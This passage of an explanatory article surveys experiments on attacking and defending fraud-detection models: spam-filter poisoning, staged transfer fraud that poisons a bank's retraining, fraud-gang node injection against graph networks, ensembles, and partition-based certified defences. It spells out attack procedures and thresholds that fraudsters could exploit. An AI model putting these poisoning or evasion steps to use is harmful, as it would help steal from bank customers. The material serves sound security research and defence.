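| None | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 71% | 66% |
| 100% | 65% | 60% |

The benefit is modest, since almost two thirds of the frauds still succeeded. Zoldi and Liu argue that the test favoured the attacker, who would rarely have so many real transactions with complete histories. At 20 queries a day per identity, collecting a million scores would also take, for example, 1,000 identities 50 days. However, the company was testing its own invention against a single simulated attacker, and the patent does not show that any bank uses the method.

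More importantly, swapping scores below the threshold can mislead only an attacker who sees the scores. If customers learn only whether the bank approved a payment, the swap changes nothing they see. The method also needs care at a lender with two thresholds, like the one with 0.5 and 0.9, because swapping scores of 0.45 and 0.55 would send the wrong person to the review queue.

### Honest customers who look like one attacker

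False positive rates that seem tiny in an experiment can be a problem for a bank. If each payment has an independent 0.1% chance of triggering a false alarm, a customer who makes 500 payments a year has a 39% chance of at least one. Chen and colleagues conceded that a rate below 0.1% might be necessary in practice. For the lender with 50,000 applications a day, 0.1% would mean 50 extra alerts a day, a quarter of its investigators' spare capacity. At 6%, the higher of the two rates for Lee and colleagues' detector, there would be 3,000, which would overwhelm the review queue even without an attack.

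These errors mostly affect customers who share an internet connection or a device. Suppose a hall of residence sends all its internet traffic through one network address, and the bank accepts 20 applications per address per day. At the start of term, 60 students apply for an account in one day, and the bank turns 40 away. If it raises the limit to 60, the students can all apply, but an attacker can also send three times as many applications from every address they control. Limits per device cause the same problem for families who share a tablet and people who use a library computer. Customers who can afford their own phone and connection rarely have this problem.

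A shared limit, though meant to defend against floods, also makes an availability attack easy. Anyone in the hall who sends 20 applications in the morning locks out everybody else for the day, although the attack affects only the people at that address.

The bank can reduce the damage by asking for more evidence when an address exceeds its limit, instead of refusing the application. The 40 students then spend a few minutes photographing their passports, while an attacker needs a convincing document for each additional application. This costs the bank more per application and still excludes some honest people, particularly those without a passport or a working camera.

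## Experiments on corrupting a fraud model through retraining

Rate limits and query monitoring restrict what an attacker can send and learn, but the inputs that get through can still affect an organisation's next model if it is trained on them. One of the best-known early experiments on this used email rather than payments.

### A spam filter trained on the attacker's mail

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the scores of the most telling words in a message. If a word appears in a share $s$ of the spam messages in the training data and a share $h$ of the legitimate ones, its basic score is

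$$\frac{s}{s+h}$$

The attacker sent emails that each contained tens of thousands of words. The organisation correctly labelled them as spam and trained its filter on them, so ordinary words began to look like signs of spam. Suppose that the training data contain 5,000 messages of each kind, and that the word "plumber" appears in 20 legitimate messages and one spam message. After 101 attack emails, the word's spam score rises from 0.05 to 0.83. A more common word, which appears in 1,000 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages, would rise only from 0.05 to 0.13. The attack works mainly through words that are rare in the original training data.

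With 101 attack emails in a training set of 10,000, about 1%, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would be better off without the filter at that error rate. The attacker's share of the training text was much larger than 1%, because the attack emails were very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other mail combined, so at 1% they would have made up about three quarters of the words in the training set.

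The researchers also tried to block a specific email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. They sent 300 attack emails containing words that the attacker guessed would appear in that email. Guessing 30% of the words correctly was enough to change the filter's decision on 60% of the 20 target emails.

Their main defence tested each incoming email before the filter learned from it. They trained small filters on 20 messages with and without the new email, compared their errors on 50 other messages, and repeated this five times. If the email did too much harm, they left it out of the training data. The test caught every email that contained a dictionary and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against emails aimed at a single target email, because the harm would only appear when the target arrived. They also tried adjusting the filter's thresholds to the data. This stopped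 the filter from labelling legitimate mail as spam, but put almost all real spam in the "unsure" category. A lender with the same problem would have to send almost every fraud case to its review queue.

### Thirty bank customers and a patient attacker

Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, tested poisoning on bank transfers and described their work as the first on poisoning in fraud detection. They used two datasets from an Italian bank, one with 583,920 legitimate transfers from 2012 and 2013 and the other with 470,950 from 2014 and 2015. The bank had supplied very few real frauds, so they added artificial ones until these made up about 1% of each dataset.

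The simulated attacker had malware on the devices of 30 customers, could see their past transfers and could make new ones in their names. The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker studied each victim's habits and drafted transfers with plausible amounts and times.
2. A surrogate model, trained on the older dataset, scored the drafts. If it rejected one, the attacker lowered the amount and tried again, or gave up when the amount became too small.
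3. The attacker submitted the remaining transfers to the bank. If the bank's model flagged one, the bank protected that victim for the rest of the attack.
4. The bank labelled the transfers that its model had passed as legitimate and included them in the next retraining.
5. The attacker waited for the retraining and then tried larger amounts and more transfers.

The simulation covered two months, during which the bank retrained its model every week or every two weeks. The bank gave recent transfers more weight, and a transfer lost half its weight in about four months. The simulation tested six detection systems against attackers with three levels of knowledge. An attacker with no knowledge of the bank's system had to guess its features and retraining schedule. One with partial knowledge knew both of these but not the type of model or its training data, and one with full knowledge had an exact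 copy of the model.

Paladini and colleagues report that when the attacker had no knowledge or partial knowledge, the bank flagged at least one fraud for 55% to 91% of victims, though the lowest value in their tables is 53%. The attacker still stole an average of €41,995 to €388,342, depending on the detection system and the strategy. Partial knowledge brought no consistent advantage over none. With full knowledge, the attacker stole up to €1,029,231 and was never caught, because the surrogate filtered out every transfer that the bank would have flagged.

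In the tests with limited knowledge, the accepted frauds made up only 0.011% to 0.024% of all transfers, or roughly 55 to 115 records. That is far below the malicious-error limit discussed earlier, but the attacker did not care about the model's error on the other 58,000 or so customers.

It is less clear how much of the theft was due to poisoning, because none of the experiments ran the same attack against a model that never retrained. The attacker planned to raise the amounts in every round anyway, and accepted frauds also changed the victims' histories. Once a customer has apparently sent money to an account three times, a fourth transfer looks more normal, even if the model's parameters have not changed. Retraining twice as often made no substantial difference to most results, which is at least consistent with these histories playing a large role. The exception was the neural network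 under full knowledge, where the attacker stole almost twice as much money with weekly retraining.

The simulation also left out customer complaints. The bank protected a customer only if its own model flagged a fraud, even though losses averaged between €1,400 and €12,900 per victim. Real customers would often notice the missing money and complain, and the bank could then correct the labels. The shared origin of the two datasets also helped the attacker, as Paladini and colleagues acknowledge, because a surrogate trained on another bank's customers might be less accurate.

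### Adding artificial attacks to the training data

Paladini and colleagues developed a defence based on adversarial training, which teaches a model to recognise attacks by including examples of them in its training data. Their method starts with real, legitimate transfers. It keeps the amount and time, which an attacker can imitate, but replaces details such as the recipient's account and the network address, which an attacker who wants the money can't easily copy. If the current model accepts the altered transfer, the bank labels it as fraud and adds it to the training data.

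The table shows losses to an attacker who increased the amounts quickly, when the models were retrained every two weeks. The active learning system combined a random forest with a neural network that looked for unusual transfers. XGBoost adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The support vector machine separates the two classes with a linear boundary.

| Detection system | No attacker knowledge, no defence | No attacker knowledge, with defence | Full attacker knowledge, no defence | Full attacker knowledge, with defence |
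|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | €62,549 | €54,517 | €279,612 | €210,141 |
| Random forest | €65,107 | €4,330 | €347,093 | €126,509 |
| Logistic regression | €238,913 | €36,243 | €871,092 | €360,892 |
| XGBoost | €264,530 | €0 | €468,046 | €146,059 |
| Neural network | €273,443 | €151,071 | €488,120 | €374,888 |
| Support vector machine | €349,876 | €30,637 | €1,029,231 | €161,967 |

When the attacker had limited knowledge and the model was retrained every two weeks, the defence reduced losses by 45% to 100% in every test except those with active learning, where the effect ranged from a 71% reduction to a 32% increase. (The paper's introduction presents the 32% as a reduction, but the results show losses rising from €46,622 to €61,491.) Against an attacker with full knowledge, the defence reduced losses by 18% to 84%, but the bank still never caught the attacker.

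The defence worked mostly by blocking the first fraud against each victim. If that fraud succeeded, the defence was much less effective at stopping later ones. Paladini and colleagues suggest generating better examples of these later frauds, and they leave the study of attacks adapted to the defence to future research.

The defence also raised false positives by 13.37% to 82.72%, depending on the model. Before the defence, the models already flagged between 4% and 9% of legitimate transfers. If a bank handles 10,000 legitimate transfers a day and flags 5% of them, its daily false alarms would rise from 500 to between 567 and 914. At 24 reviews per investigator per day, the bank would need about 3 to 17 more investigators. A defence against poisoning can therefore use up the spare review capacity that the bank needs to handle chaff.

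Two existing defences gave little protection. The first removed unusual records from the training data, but these frauds imitated normal transfers. The second was standard adversarial training, which changes each training example slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error. The researchers could compare it only on the neural network, where average losses rose by 13% when the attacker had no knowledge and fell by 4% and 6% with partial and full knowledge. The large improvements in the credit experiments described earlier came from testing a model against the kind of attack it had trained on, whereas here the attack was quite different from the training examples.

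### Would a loud flood work better?

Paladini and colleagues' attack depends on avoiding detection and moving slowly. The surrogate rejected about nine in ten drafts, and the attacker avoided making several transfers within the same hour or day, which would look suspicious. The bank assigned all the labels, so the attacker could get a fraud labelled as legitimate only by getting it past the model first.

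This is a serious obstacle to flooding a model with contradictory records. The model flags records that closely resemble known frauds, as in the earlier example with 40 lookalikes, so they don't get the label "legitimate". The attacker has to start with payments that the model accepts and change them gradually, like the attacker who stayed just inside the boundary of Kloft and Laskov's detector.

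Extra volume can also make each payment more suspicious. All of Paladini and colleagues' models used the number of recent transfers as a feature. *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Ventura, 2022), a master's thesis from the same university, compared raising the amounts with raising the number of transfers. It tested eight types of model with 15 victims over up to eight weeks. Raising only the amounts helped the attacker, especially for transfers abroad and with retraining every two weeks, whereas raising the number was more complicated and less cautious. This is direct evidence against using volume to poison a bank model, but it only covers extra transfers from the same victims. An attacker with thousands of Sybil identities could keep the number per account low.

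A flood might still corrupt the labels if it overwhelmed the investigators. Suppose a payment company gets 1,000 ordinary alerts a day and can review 1,200. It picks which alerts to review at random, releases the payments it has no time to review, and labels them legitimate unless somebody complains. The attacker sends payments between accounts they control, so nobody complains. All of these payments resemble the records in the region from the earlier calculation, which held 900 fraudulent records and 100 legitimate ones.

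With 1,000 chaff alerts a day, the company reviews 60% of them and labels those as fraud. Only 40% get the label "legitimate", and no number of such records can bring the region's fraud rate down to 0.5. With 4,000 chaff alerts a day, however, 76% go unreviewed. The attacker then needs

$$\frac{400}{0.76-0.5}\approx 1{,}540$$

records, which is less than half a day's chaff. This is a way for sheer volume to give an attacker some control over labels, but it depends on a careless policy. The company could prevent it by leaving unreviewed alerts out of the training data. None of the experiments in this section tested such a combined attack.

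Nelson and colleagues' attack suggests another option. It didn't need any wrong labels, since the attack emails really were spam. A fraud team could face something similar if an attacker sent records that resembled honest customers and got them labelled as fraud. If a region has $N$ records, of which $F$ are frauds, the number of extra fraud labels needed to push its fraud rate up to a threshold $\tau$ is

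$$k=\frac{\tau N-F}{1-\tau}$$

In a region with 990 legitimate records and 10 frauds, an attacker must add 980 records labelled as fraud to bring the fraud share up to a threshold of 0.5, but only 100 for a threshold of 0.1. A low threshold therefore makes it easier to get honest customers flagged, although it also makes frauds harder to hide.

The attacker would need far more records than a spammer, though, because one email can contain 90,000 words, while a payment has only one amount and one time. With a threshold of 0.1, contaminating 1,000 regions of this size would take 100,000 records, or 10% of the million honest ones. The attacker would also have to report the payments as fraud to get them labeled that way, because the model would pass most payments that look honest. Gmail has faced mass false reports of this kind, as a later section explains.

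In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mention research in which randomly corrupted labels made fraud detection worse. This is closer to the goal of making a model worse for everybody, but it shows the effect of wrong labels already in the data, not whether an outsider could put them there. They also warn that many defences have been tested only on simplified benchmarks rather than under real financial conditions.

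### Fraud gangs and graph neural networks

When a model uses a graph, new accounts can also change the scores of existing ones without retraining. Each account, claim or review in the graph is a node, and related nodes are connected. A graph neural network scores a node by combining its features with information from its neighbours, and usually from their neighbours as well. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) explains that this suits fraud detection because fraudsters share devices, addresses and payment methods, so their connections can reveal fraud that a single record doesn't. But fraudsters can also connect to legitimate accounts, which makes the information from their neighbours misleading.

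In a toy version, an account's score is the average of its own suspicion and the mean suspicion of its neighbours. An account at 0.9 with four neighbours at 0.8 scores 0.85. If a gang connects 12 innocent-looking new accounts to it, each with a suspicion of 0.1, the neighbours' mean drops to 0.275 and the account's score to 0.59. Real networks learn how much weight to give each neighbour, and some versions built for fraud detection try to filter out misleading neighbours.

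Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, tested how far a gang could exploit this. They used fake news articles, spam reviews and medical insurance claims, and grouped the fraudulent nodes by signs of collusion, such as the same user sharing several fake articles. Their attack program designed all the new nodes and their connections at once to lower the whole group's fraud scores. The attacker could see the graph and some of the labels, and practised on a surrogate detector without access to the real one. The real detector had already finished training, so this was an evasion attack rather than poisoning.

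The table shows the share of fraudulent nodes that three specialised fraud detectors missed before and after the attack. The surrogate was a simpler type of graph network.

| Data | Average group size | Average number of new nodes | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 11.6 | 52 | 48% → 88% | 56% → 89% | 22% → 41% |
| Reviews | 4.9 | 25 | 30% → 56% | 59% → 94% | 28% → 30% |
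| Insurance claims | 5.5 | 19 | 16% → 19% | 16% → 20% | 16% → 27% |

The attack worked well on news but poorly on insurance, which is the closest of the three to a bank's or insurer's risk model. On these numbers, a gang would have to file 19 extra claims to hide between 0.1 and 0.6 additional frauds on average, which is only worthwhile if fake claims cost very little. The detectors also missed many frauds before the attack, particularly in the news data. The attack on insurance claims did somewhat better when the surrogate was the same type as the detector, with GAGA missing 35% of the fraudulent claims. Two general-purpose graph networks missed almost all of them under those conditions, so the specialised designs appear to offer real protection.

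Choi and colleagues found that larger gangs were more dangerous. They measured size by counting a group's members and their direct neighbours. In the news data, the share of frauds that CARE-GNN missed rose from 48% to 59% for groups of up to 10 nodes, and from 55% to 99% for groups of more than 1,000. But the rule for setting the attacker's budget gave each small group one fake node and each of the largest at least 50, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a gang's size from the effect of the number of fake nodes. Even one fake node helped. *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025), a survey, also describes an attack that adds one carefully designed fake account next to another so that both escape detection.

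*The Confidence Trap* (2026) studies attacks that change a graph network's confidence without changing its classification. As an illustration rather than a measured result, it describes a fraud score that falls from 99% to 60%. At the lender with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, this would move an application from automatic refusal to the review queue, so a gang could use its connections to create work for investigators.

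*Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) proposes a detector for injected nodes that needs no labelled examples of attacks. Its tests include fraudsters who connect themselves to the ten most connected legitimate nodes. The paper doesn't cover attacks that manipulate the graph or labels during training. *JANUS* (2025) notes that in earlier attacks, many new nodes may each look normal in their own neighbourhood but together visibly change the whole graph. A flood of new accounts is especially likely to cause such a change. *JANUS* presents a stealthier attack designed to avoid this by imitating the structure of the original graph.

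### Share, labels and timing

The three main experiments had different goals, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the conditions for success are.

| Experiment | Attacker's share of the data | Who controlled the labels | Retraining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues, dictionary attack | 1% of messages, about 75% of words | The organisation, which labelled the attack mail correctly as spam | Periodic, for example weekly | 36% of legitimate mail misclassified |
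| Paladini and colleagues, limited knowledge | 0.011–0.024% of transfers | The bank, which labelled frauds as legitimate if its model passed them | Every week or two weeks | €41,995 to €388,342 stolen from 30 victims |
| Choi and colleagues, surrogate of a different type | 0.02–0.3% of nodes per gang | Not relevant, since the detector had finished training before the attack | None | Missed frauds up by 2 to 40 percentage points |

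Attacks aimed at only a few cases needed the smallest shares of corrupted training data. Spoiling the spam filter for all mail took a much larger share, at least when measured in words. Choi and colleagues, like Lunghi and colleagues, consider poisoning difficult because of the amount of training data involved, but the transfer experiment suggests that this amount does little to protect individual customers.

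In both poisoning experiments, the attacker could not choose labels but could exploit the organisation's predictable labelling process. That predictability may matter more than how often the organisation retrains. Paladini and colleagues compared weekly retraining with retraining every two weeks, and in both cases the bank trained on transfers before most victims would have had time to read a monthly statement. A bank that waited six weeks before treating an unflagged transfer as legitimate would catch many of these labelling errors, but its model would be six weeks behind on normal payment patterns. It could still add confirmed frauds immediately.

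## Experiments on ensembles

Most of the attacks described so far targeted a single model. An ensemble could be harder to fool, because the other models can outvote one that makes a mistake. Suppose that five models each miss 20% of frauds and the lender follows the majority vote. If their mistakes are independent, at least three models will miss the same fraud only 5.8% of the time. If they all miss the same frauds, the ensemble will miss 20%, just as a single model would.

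### Ways to make models differ

| What differs | How it works | Attack it might hinder |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | Each model learns from a different selection of records | Poisoning with a few records |
| Features | One model looks at device history, another at income and employment | Evasion by changing a few fields |
| Algorithm | A random forest, a neural network and a simpler model learn from the same data | Evasion that exploits a weakness of one algorithm |
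| Active model | The system picks one of its models at random for each application | Probing, because the same query can get different answers |

Models that use different algorithms are easy to combine but may still share a weakness. If they all rely on applicants' stated income, a false figure can cause errors in all of them. Using different features for each model avoids this, provided that the attacker can't control all the features. *Multiple classifier systems under attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2010) studied a related idea in spam filters, examining whether training models on different records or random subsets of features would spread a filter's weights more evenly, making it less dependent on a few features an attacker might change.

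Picking the active model at random is especially weak against repeated attempts. Suppose one model in five accepts a particular fraudulent application. A majority vote would block it every time, but random selection lets it through 20% of the time, so a fraudster who makes ten attempts has an 89% chance of at least one success. The lender could tie the choice of model to the applicant's bank account, but an attacker with Sybil identities has many accounts.

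### Bagging

Bagging trains each model on its own random sample of the training data. The system draws records one at a time and puts each one back, so a sample can contain some records twice and others not at all.

*Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2011) tests bagging as a defence against poisoning on a widely used spam filter and a web-based intrusion detection system. Earlier work had found that bagging reduces the influence of outliers, especially if the system draws the most unusual records less often. Biggio and colleagues argued that poisoned records are a kind of outlier and described their preliminary results as very promising.

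That argument applies better to the emails containing tens of thousands of words than to the Italian bank experiment. The frauds in that experiment imitated normal transfers, so sampling unusual records less often would probably help as little as removing them did.

Bagging also doesn't keep a poisoned record away from most of the models if each sample is as large as the original data set, because a given record ends up in about 63% of the samples. Smaller samples keep poisoned records out of more models, but only when there are few such records. With samples of 100 records from a data set of 10,000, about 9.5% of the models train on at least one poisoned record if there are ten in the data set, and about 63% do if there are a hundred.

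### A guarantee for a limited number of records

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, found a way to guarantee that a small number of poisoned records can't change a decision. Their method never gives the same record to two models:

1. A hash function converts each training record into a number. The number depends only on that record, so adding or removing other records doesn't change it.
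2. The system divides the number by $k$ and uses the remainder to assign the record to one of $k$ partitions.
3. It trains a separate model on each partition.
4. The models vote on each new case.

An added record changes only one partition, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 50 models vote 35 to 15 that an application is fraudulent. Each vote that an attacker turns reduces the lead by two, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. If the winning side has $n_1$ votes and the other side has $n_2$, the decision is safe against

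$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

added or removed records, where $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the losing side and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down. Ten added records can at worst produce a 25–25 tie. If the lender treats ties as fraud, the application still counts as fraudulent and the guarantee covers ten records. If it treats ties as genuine, the guarantee covers only nine.

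Altering an existing record counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the altered version may be assigned to a different partition. The same vote is therefore safe against only five altered records, or four if ties count as genuine.

Levine and Feizi also designed a version to defend against attackers who can change only labels. Each model learns from all the records but sees labels only for those in its own partition. The hash ignores the label, so changing one label affects only one model. This could help a bank whose customers falsely report genuine payments as fraud, but it would not help against an attacker who can submit new records.

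The experiments tested both versions on images. For handwritten digits, the decisions on at least half of the test images were safe against more than 500 added or removed training images. The number was 20 for traffic signs and nine for CIFAR-10, a harder collection of small colour photographs. For the label version, the numbers were more than 600 changed labels for digits and more than 300 for CIFAR-10.

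A unanimous vote of 50 models is safe against at most 25 added records, so an attack that adds thousands exceeds the guarantee. Guaranteeing safety against 1,000 added records would take at least 2,000 models. A lender with a million records could then train each model on only 500, including about five frauds at a base rate of 1%. If a model needs $n$ records to work well, a lender with $N$ records can train $N/n$ models, so the guarantee covers at most $N/(2n)$ added records. With a million records and 10,000 per model, the limit is 50 added records.

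Later work has improved the method without removing this limit. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each partition to train several models, which strengthens the guarantees. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both methods come within a constant factor of the best possible protection if its conjecture is true and they use the most data-efficient way of training. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), partitioning also protects against hidden triggers, like the phrase that made language models write gibberish, if the trigger does nothing without poisoned training data.

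The guarantee is a minimum, so the eleventh record won't necessarily change the decision. In the earlier example, a region has 900 frauds and 100 legitimate cases. If a lender splits the data among 50 models, each gets about 18 frauds and two legitimate cases. An attacker has to add 16 records labelled "legitimate" to bring one model's estimate down to 0.5, so doing this to 26 models takes 416 records. That is far more than the guaranteed ten, but only about half of the 800 needed to mislead a single model trained on all the data.

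Partitioning thus reduces the number of records this attack needs if the attacker can work out which partition each record will join. An attacker who can't would spread the records over all the partitions and again need roughly 800. Partitioning protects well against a few records with unusually large influence, but it makes little difference to an attacker who relies on outnumbering the honest records and can't target partitions.

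### Partitioning by source

A lender might get more protection by assigning records to partitions by source. The proof allows any hash that depends only on the record, so the lender could use a verified field, such as the broker who introduced the applicant. All the records from one broker would then train the same model. A dishonest broker could send 10,000 false records and still change only one vote, so a 35–15 decision would be safe against ten dishonest brokers rather than just ten false records. This is an inference from the proof, not an experimental result. Levine and Feizi tested the method on images, which they assigned by the sum of their pixel values.

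The strength of the guarantee depends on what the lender counts as a source. If every customer is a separate source, an attacker can exceed the guarantee with 11 Sybil identities, which would cost €550 at the earlier hypothetical price of €50 each. Brokers are harder to create in bulk. The lender could treat its public website as one more source, so that a flood through it would corrupt only one model.

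That arrangement would waste a lot of data if most applications came through the website. Levine and Feizi prefer partitions of roughly equal size, and sources rarely contribute equal amounts of data. A model trained on one broker's customers may also misjudge customers from other sources. If this made the honest models disagree more often and reduced a typical vote from 35–15 to 28–22, the guarantee would fall from ten sources to three.

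### Combining weak defences

None of this protects against evasion, where the attacker only needs an input that enough of the models get wrong. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They worked with image classifiers and assumed that the attacker knew the models and the defences completely. They attacked three combinations:

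- Feature squeezing runs a classifier on an image and two simplified copies, one with fewer colours and one smoothed. It flags the image if the results differ too much.
- An ensemble of specialists adds classifiers for sets of digits that attacks often confuse. Low agreement among the classifiers suggests an attack.
- Three detectors from separate research groups examine the same image, and the system flags it if any of them does.

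The attacks defeated all of these. The table shows how much they had to change an image on average, measured as a distance between the original and altered pixel values.

| Combination | Images | Change needed | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Digits | 4.76 | 3.86 against colour reduction alone |
| Feature squeezing | Colour photographs | 0.60 | 0.95 against colour reduction alone |
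| Specialists | Digits | 2.50 | 1.38 against one ordinary classifier |
| Three detectors | Colour photographs | 0.18 | 0.11 against an unprotected classifier |

Fooling the combinations usually required larger changes than fooling their parts, but He and colleagues still considered these changes small. On the photographs, fooling feature squeezing took a smaller change than fooling one of its parts, probably because the attack's search happened to work better against the combination.

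He et al. also built images to fool one detector and tested them on the other two. Images that fooled a detector trained to recognise altered images also fooled one that looks for statistically unusual images 96% of the time, but the rate in the other direction was only 21%. Attacks therefore often transfer between models, but how often depends heavily on the pair. Adding a detector that nearly always fails when an existing one does brings little benefit.

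The results may be too pessimistic for a lender, because few fraudsters know every model in an ensemble and larger changes can cost them money. Suppose a fraudster has to reduce a €5,000 transfer by €1,000 to get it past one model. If an ensemble requires a change 80% larger, the fraudster gets €3,200 instead of €4,000. That loss is modest, but someone altering a photograph loses nothing by making a larger change, as long as people don't notice it.

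*ATHENA* (2020) argues that the problem is having too few defences. It trains many classifiers on differently transformed versions of the same images. Two or three transformations are unlikely to work against every type of attack, but a larger, more diverse set can cover more of them. This is plausible for images, which can be rotated, blurred or compressed in many ways. A loan application has few fields, and it isn't obvious how to transform one such as the employer's name in a comparable way.

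Attackers can use ensembles too. In the thesis on poisoning bank models, Ventura combined several models into a surrogate. A fraud that gets past several different models is more likely to get past an unknown one. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) studies transferable attacks on card-fraud models, using gradient-based methods with and without access to the target model.

### Ensembles on bank transfers

In a master's thesis from Milan, Maniscalchi (2023) compared six algorithms and two ensembles on transfers from an Italian bank. The thesis software is also called FraudBench, but it is a different project from the 2026 benchmark discussed earlier.

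Maniscalchi removed the real frauds from the data and inserted artificial ones until they made up about 1% of the training transfers. The six types of artificial fraud combined two methods with three ranges of amounts. In the first method, the thief logged in from their own device with stolen credentials. In the second, malware on the victim's device altered a transfer that the victim was making. The amounts were €100 to €1,000, €2,000 to €5,000 or €30,000 to €50,000. Maniscalchi trained each algorithm separately on each fraud type and once on a mixture of all six, which produced 42 models.

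One ensemble took a majority vote of the 42 models. The other used multiplicative weight updates, a method that gives less weight to models that have made mistakes. The models were trained on six weeks of transfers and tested on 12 weeks of new ones. The table shows the estimated losses, counting €100 for each false positive and the full amount of each missed fraud.

| Frauds inserted each week | Best single model | Majority vote | Adaptive weights |
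|---|---|---|---|
| A random type | €1.05 million | €7.27 million | €1.14 million |
| The type that most hurt the best model so far | €4.98 million | €20.54 million | €5.1 million |
| All six types in rotation | €2.88 million | €12.37 million | €2.94 million |

(The thesis misprints the loss of €5.1 million, so the table uses the value implied by its percentages.)

The majority vote rarely raised a false alarm, but it caught only 38% to 42% of the frauds. In the second scenario it lost more than the average single model. This is partly because of how Maniscalchi chose the models. For any fraud type, only 12 of the 42 had seen examples in training: six specialists and six trained on the mixture. Even if all 12 recognised a fraud, a majority would need another 10 votes. Some models recognised types they hadn't trained on, and about half of all the models caught the largest thefts with stolen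 credentials. But a majority vote clearly suits models with the same task better than a group of specialists.

The adaptive ensemble came within 8% of the best single model in every scenario, which is useful because a bank can't know in advance which model will be best. It never beat that model, though, and under the second attack it caught only 54% of frauds, with more than three false alarms for each one caught.

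Adaptive weights also give an attacker something new to corrupt. If each mistake reduces a model's weight by 10% and the bank wrongly labels 20 frauds as legitimate, a model that correctly flagged all 20 would keep only 12% of its weight, while models that missed them would lose nothing. Twenty wrong labels could therefore remove most of the best model's influence on the ensemble, even though they would hardly affect a model trained on a million records. Slower updates reduce this risk but delay the response to new kinds of fraud.

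Maniscalchi didn't test this, and none of the three scenarios included frauds shaped to evade a model. The attacker in the second scenario only chose among six ready-made types. Maniscalchi left adversarial attacks to future work. The simulated bank also took no action, such as freezing an account, when it detected a fraud, so a real attacker would have had less freedom than the simulated one.

### Ensembles under adversarial attack

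More recent tests by Zeng and colleagues did include adversarial attacks. Their ensemble averaged the fraud probabilities from a neural network, XGBoost and logistic regression. The table shows PR-AUC, the measure of precision used earlier, under an attack that needs the models' scores but not their gradients. The attack didn't have to produce valid records. The last column gives the approximate PR-AUC of random scores.

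| Data | Neural network | XGBoost | Ensemble | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD, card payments | 0.651 | 0.774 | 0.728 | 0.002 |
| IEEE-CIS, online card payments | 0.109 | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.035 |
| Lending Club, loans | 0.121 | 0.179 | 0.139 | 0.20 |
| Sparkov, simulated card payments | 0.003 | 0.109 | 0.074 | 0.006 |

The ensemble averaged the neural network and XGBoost, and its robustness fell between theirs on all four datasets. A lender that could identify the more robust model would have done better to use it alone. But that model was XGBoost on three datasets and the neural network on the fourth, so using the ensemble avoided the risk of picking the less robust one. The differences on CCFD are too small to mean much, because results there varied widely between runs.

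The ensemble did less well in another comparison, in which the attacks on three of the datasets had to follow realistic restrictions. It scored 0.794 on CCFD, against 0.598 for the undefended neural network. The two were almost equal on the Lending Club loans (0.108 and 0.105), and the ensemble scored much lower than the network on IEEE-CIS (0.030 against 0.412) and Sparkov (0.093 against 0.501). Zeng and colleagues caution that this compares different models and doesn't test an ensemble as a defence for the neural network. Still, it gives no reason to expect that combining three common algorithms will make a fraud model robust. Adversarial training helped the neural network more consistently on the three datasets with restrictions.

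### When disagreement sends a case to a person

Disagreement within an ensemble can be a sign of an attack. Feature squeezing, for example, flags an image when the classifier gives different answers for the original and a simplified copy. An image service can refuse to classify a flagged image, but a lender has to make some decision on every application, so it may send flagged ones to an investigator.

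When models make errors independently, a majority vote is more accurate, but the models also disagree more often. Suppose five models each wrongly flag 2% of honest applicants, independently of each other. A majority vote would wrongly flag only about 0.008% of these applicants, but the models would disagree on about 9.6%, nearly five times as many as a single model would flag. A lender that referred every disagreement to a person would have a very large review queue despite the vote's low false positive rate.

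Maniscalchi's results show that the choice of models greatly affects how many legitimate transfers investigators would have to review. Under the random attack, a random forest and an XGBoost model trained on all the fraud types each flagged about 0.08% of legitimate transfers. The two models could therefore have disagreed about at most 0.16% of them, or 80 in a day with 50,000 legitimate transfers. A support vector machine trained only on small thefts with stolen credentials flagged 24%. If the bank paired it with the random forest and reviewed every disagreement, investigators would get about 12,000 legitimate transfers a day.

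An attacker can deliberately make two models disagree, for example by combining an excellent income with a device that has a bad history. Each model may assess its own information correctly, so improving either one wouldn't necessarily resolve the conflict. The lender needs a person to review the application, and therefore enough staff to handle such cases.

If the lender reviews every application on which the models disagree, an attacker whose chaff always makes them disagree can use up the 50 investigators' spare time with 200 applications a day, instead of the 2,000 needed when the model flags one in ten. The attacker has to know roughly what makes the models disagree, but waiting times can help reveal this.

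A fraudster who wants to avoid review tries instead to prevent disagreement. The attacks on feature squeezing by He and colleagues made the classifier give similar wrong answers for all versions of an image, so the system detected no disagreement. Referring disagreements for review can therefore miss a carefully designed fraud while filling the queue with decoys.

The lender could protect its investigators by letting the vote decide and referring nothing to them, but it would then ignore some useful warnings. Maniscalchi's majority vote missed about 60% of the frauds, including many that some of the models had flagged. A cap on reviews of disagreements, like the earlier one for large loans, would protect the rest of the queue. The lender could also ask for another document whenever the models disagree, so that chaff without convincing documents never reaches an investigator.

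## Experiments on overloading computation and reviewers

An ensemble takes more computation than a single model, and more staff time if the lender has people review the cases on which its models disagree. An attacker can try to exhaust the lender's computing capacity or its reviewers' time.

### Many requests or expensive ones
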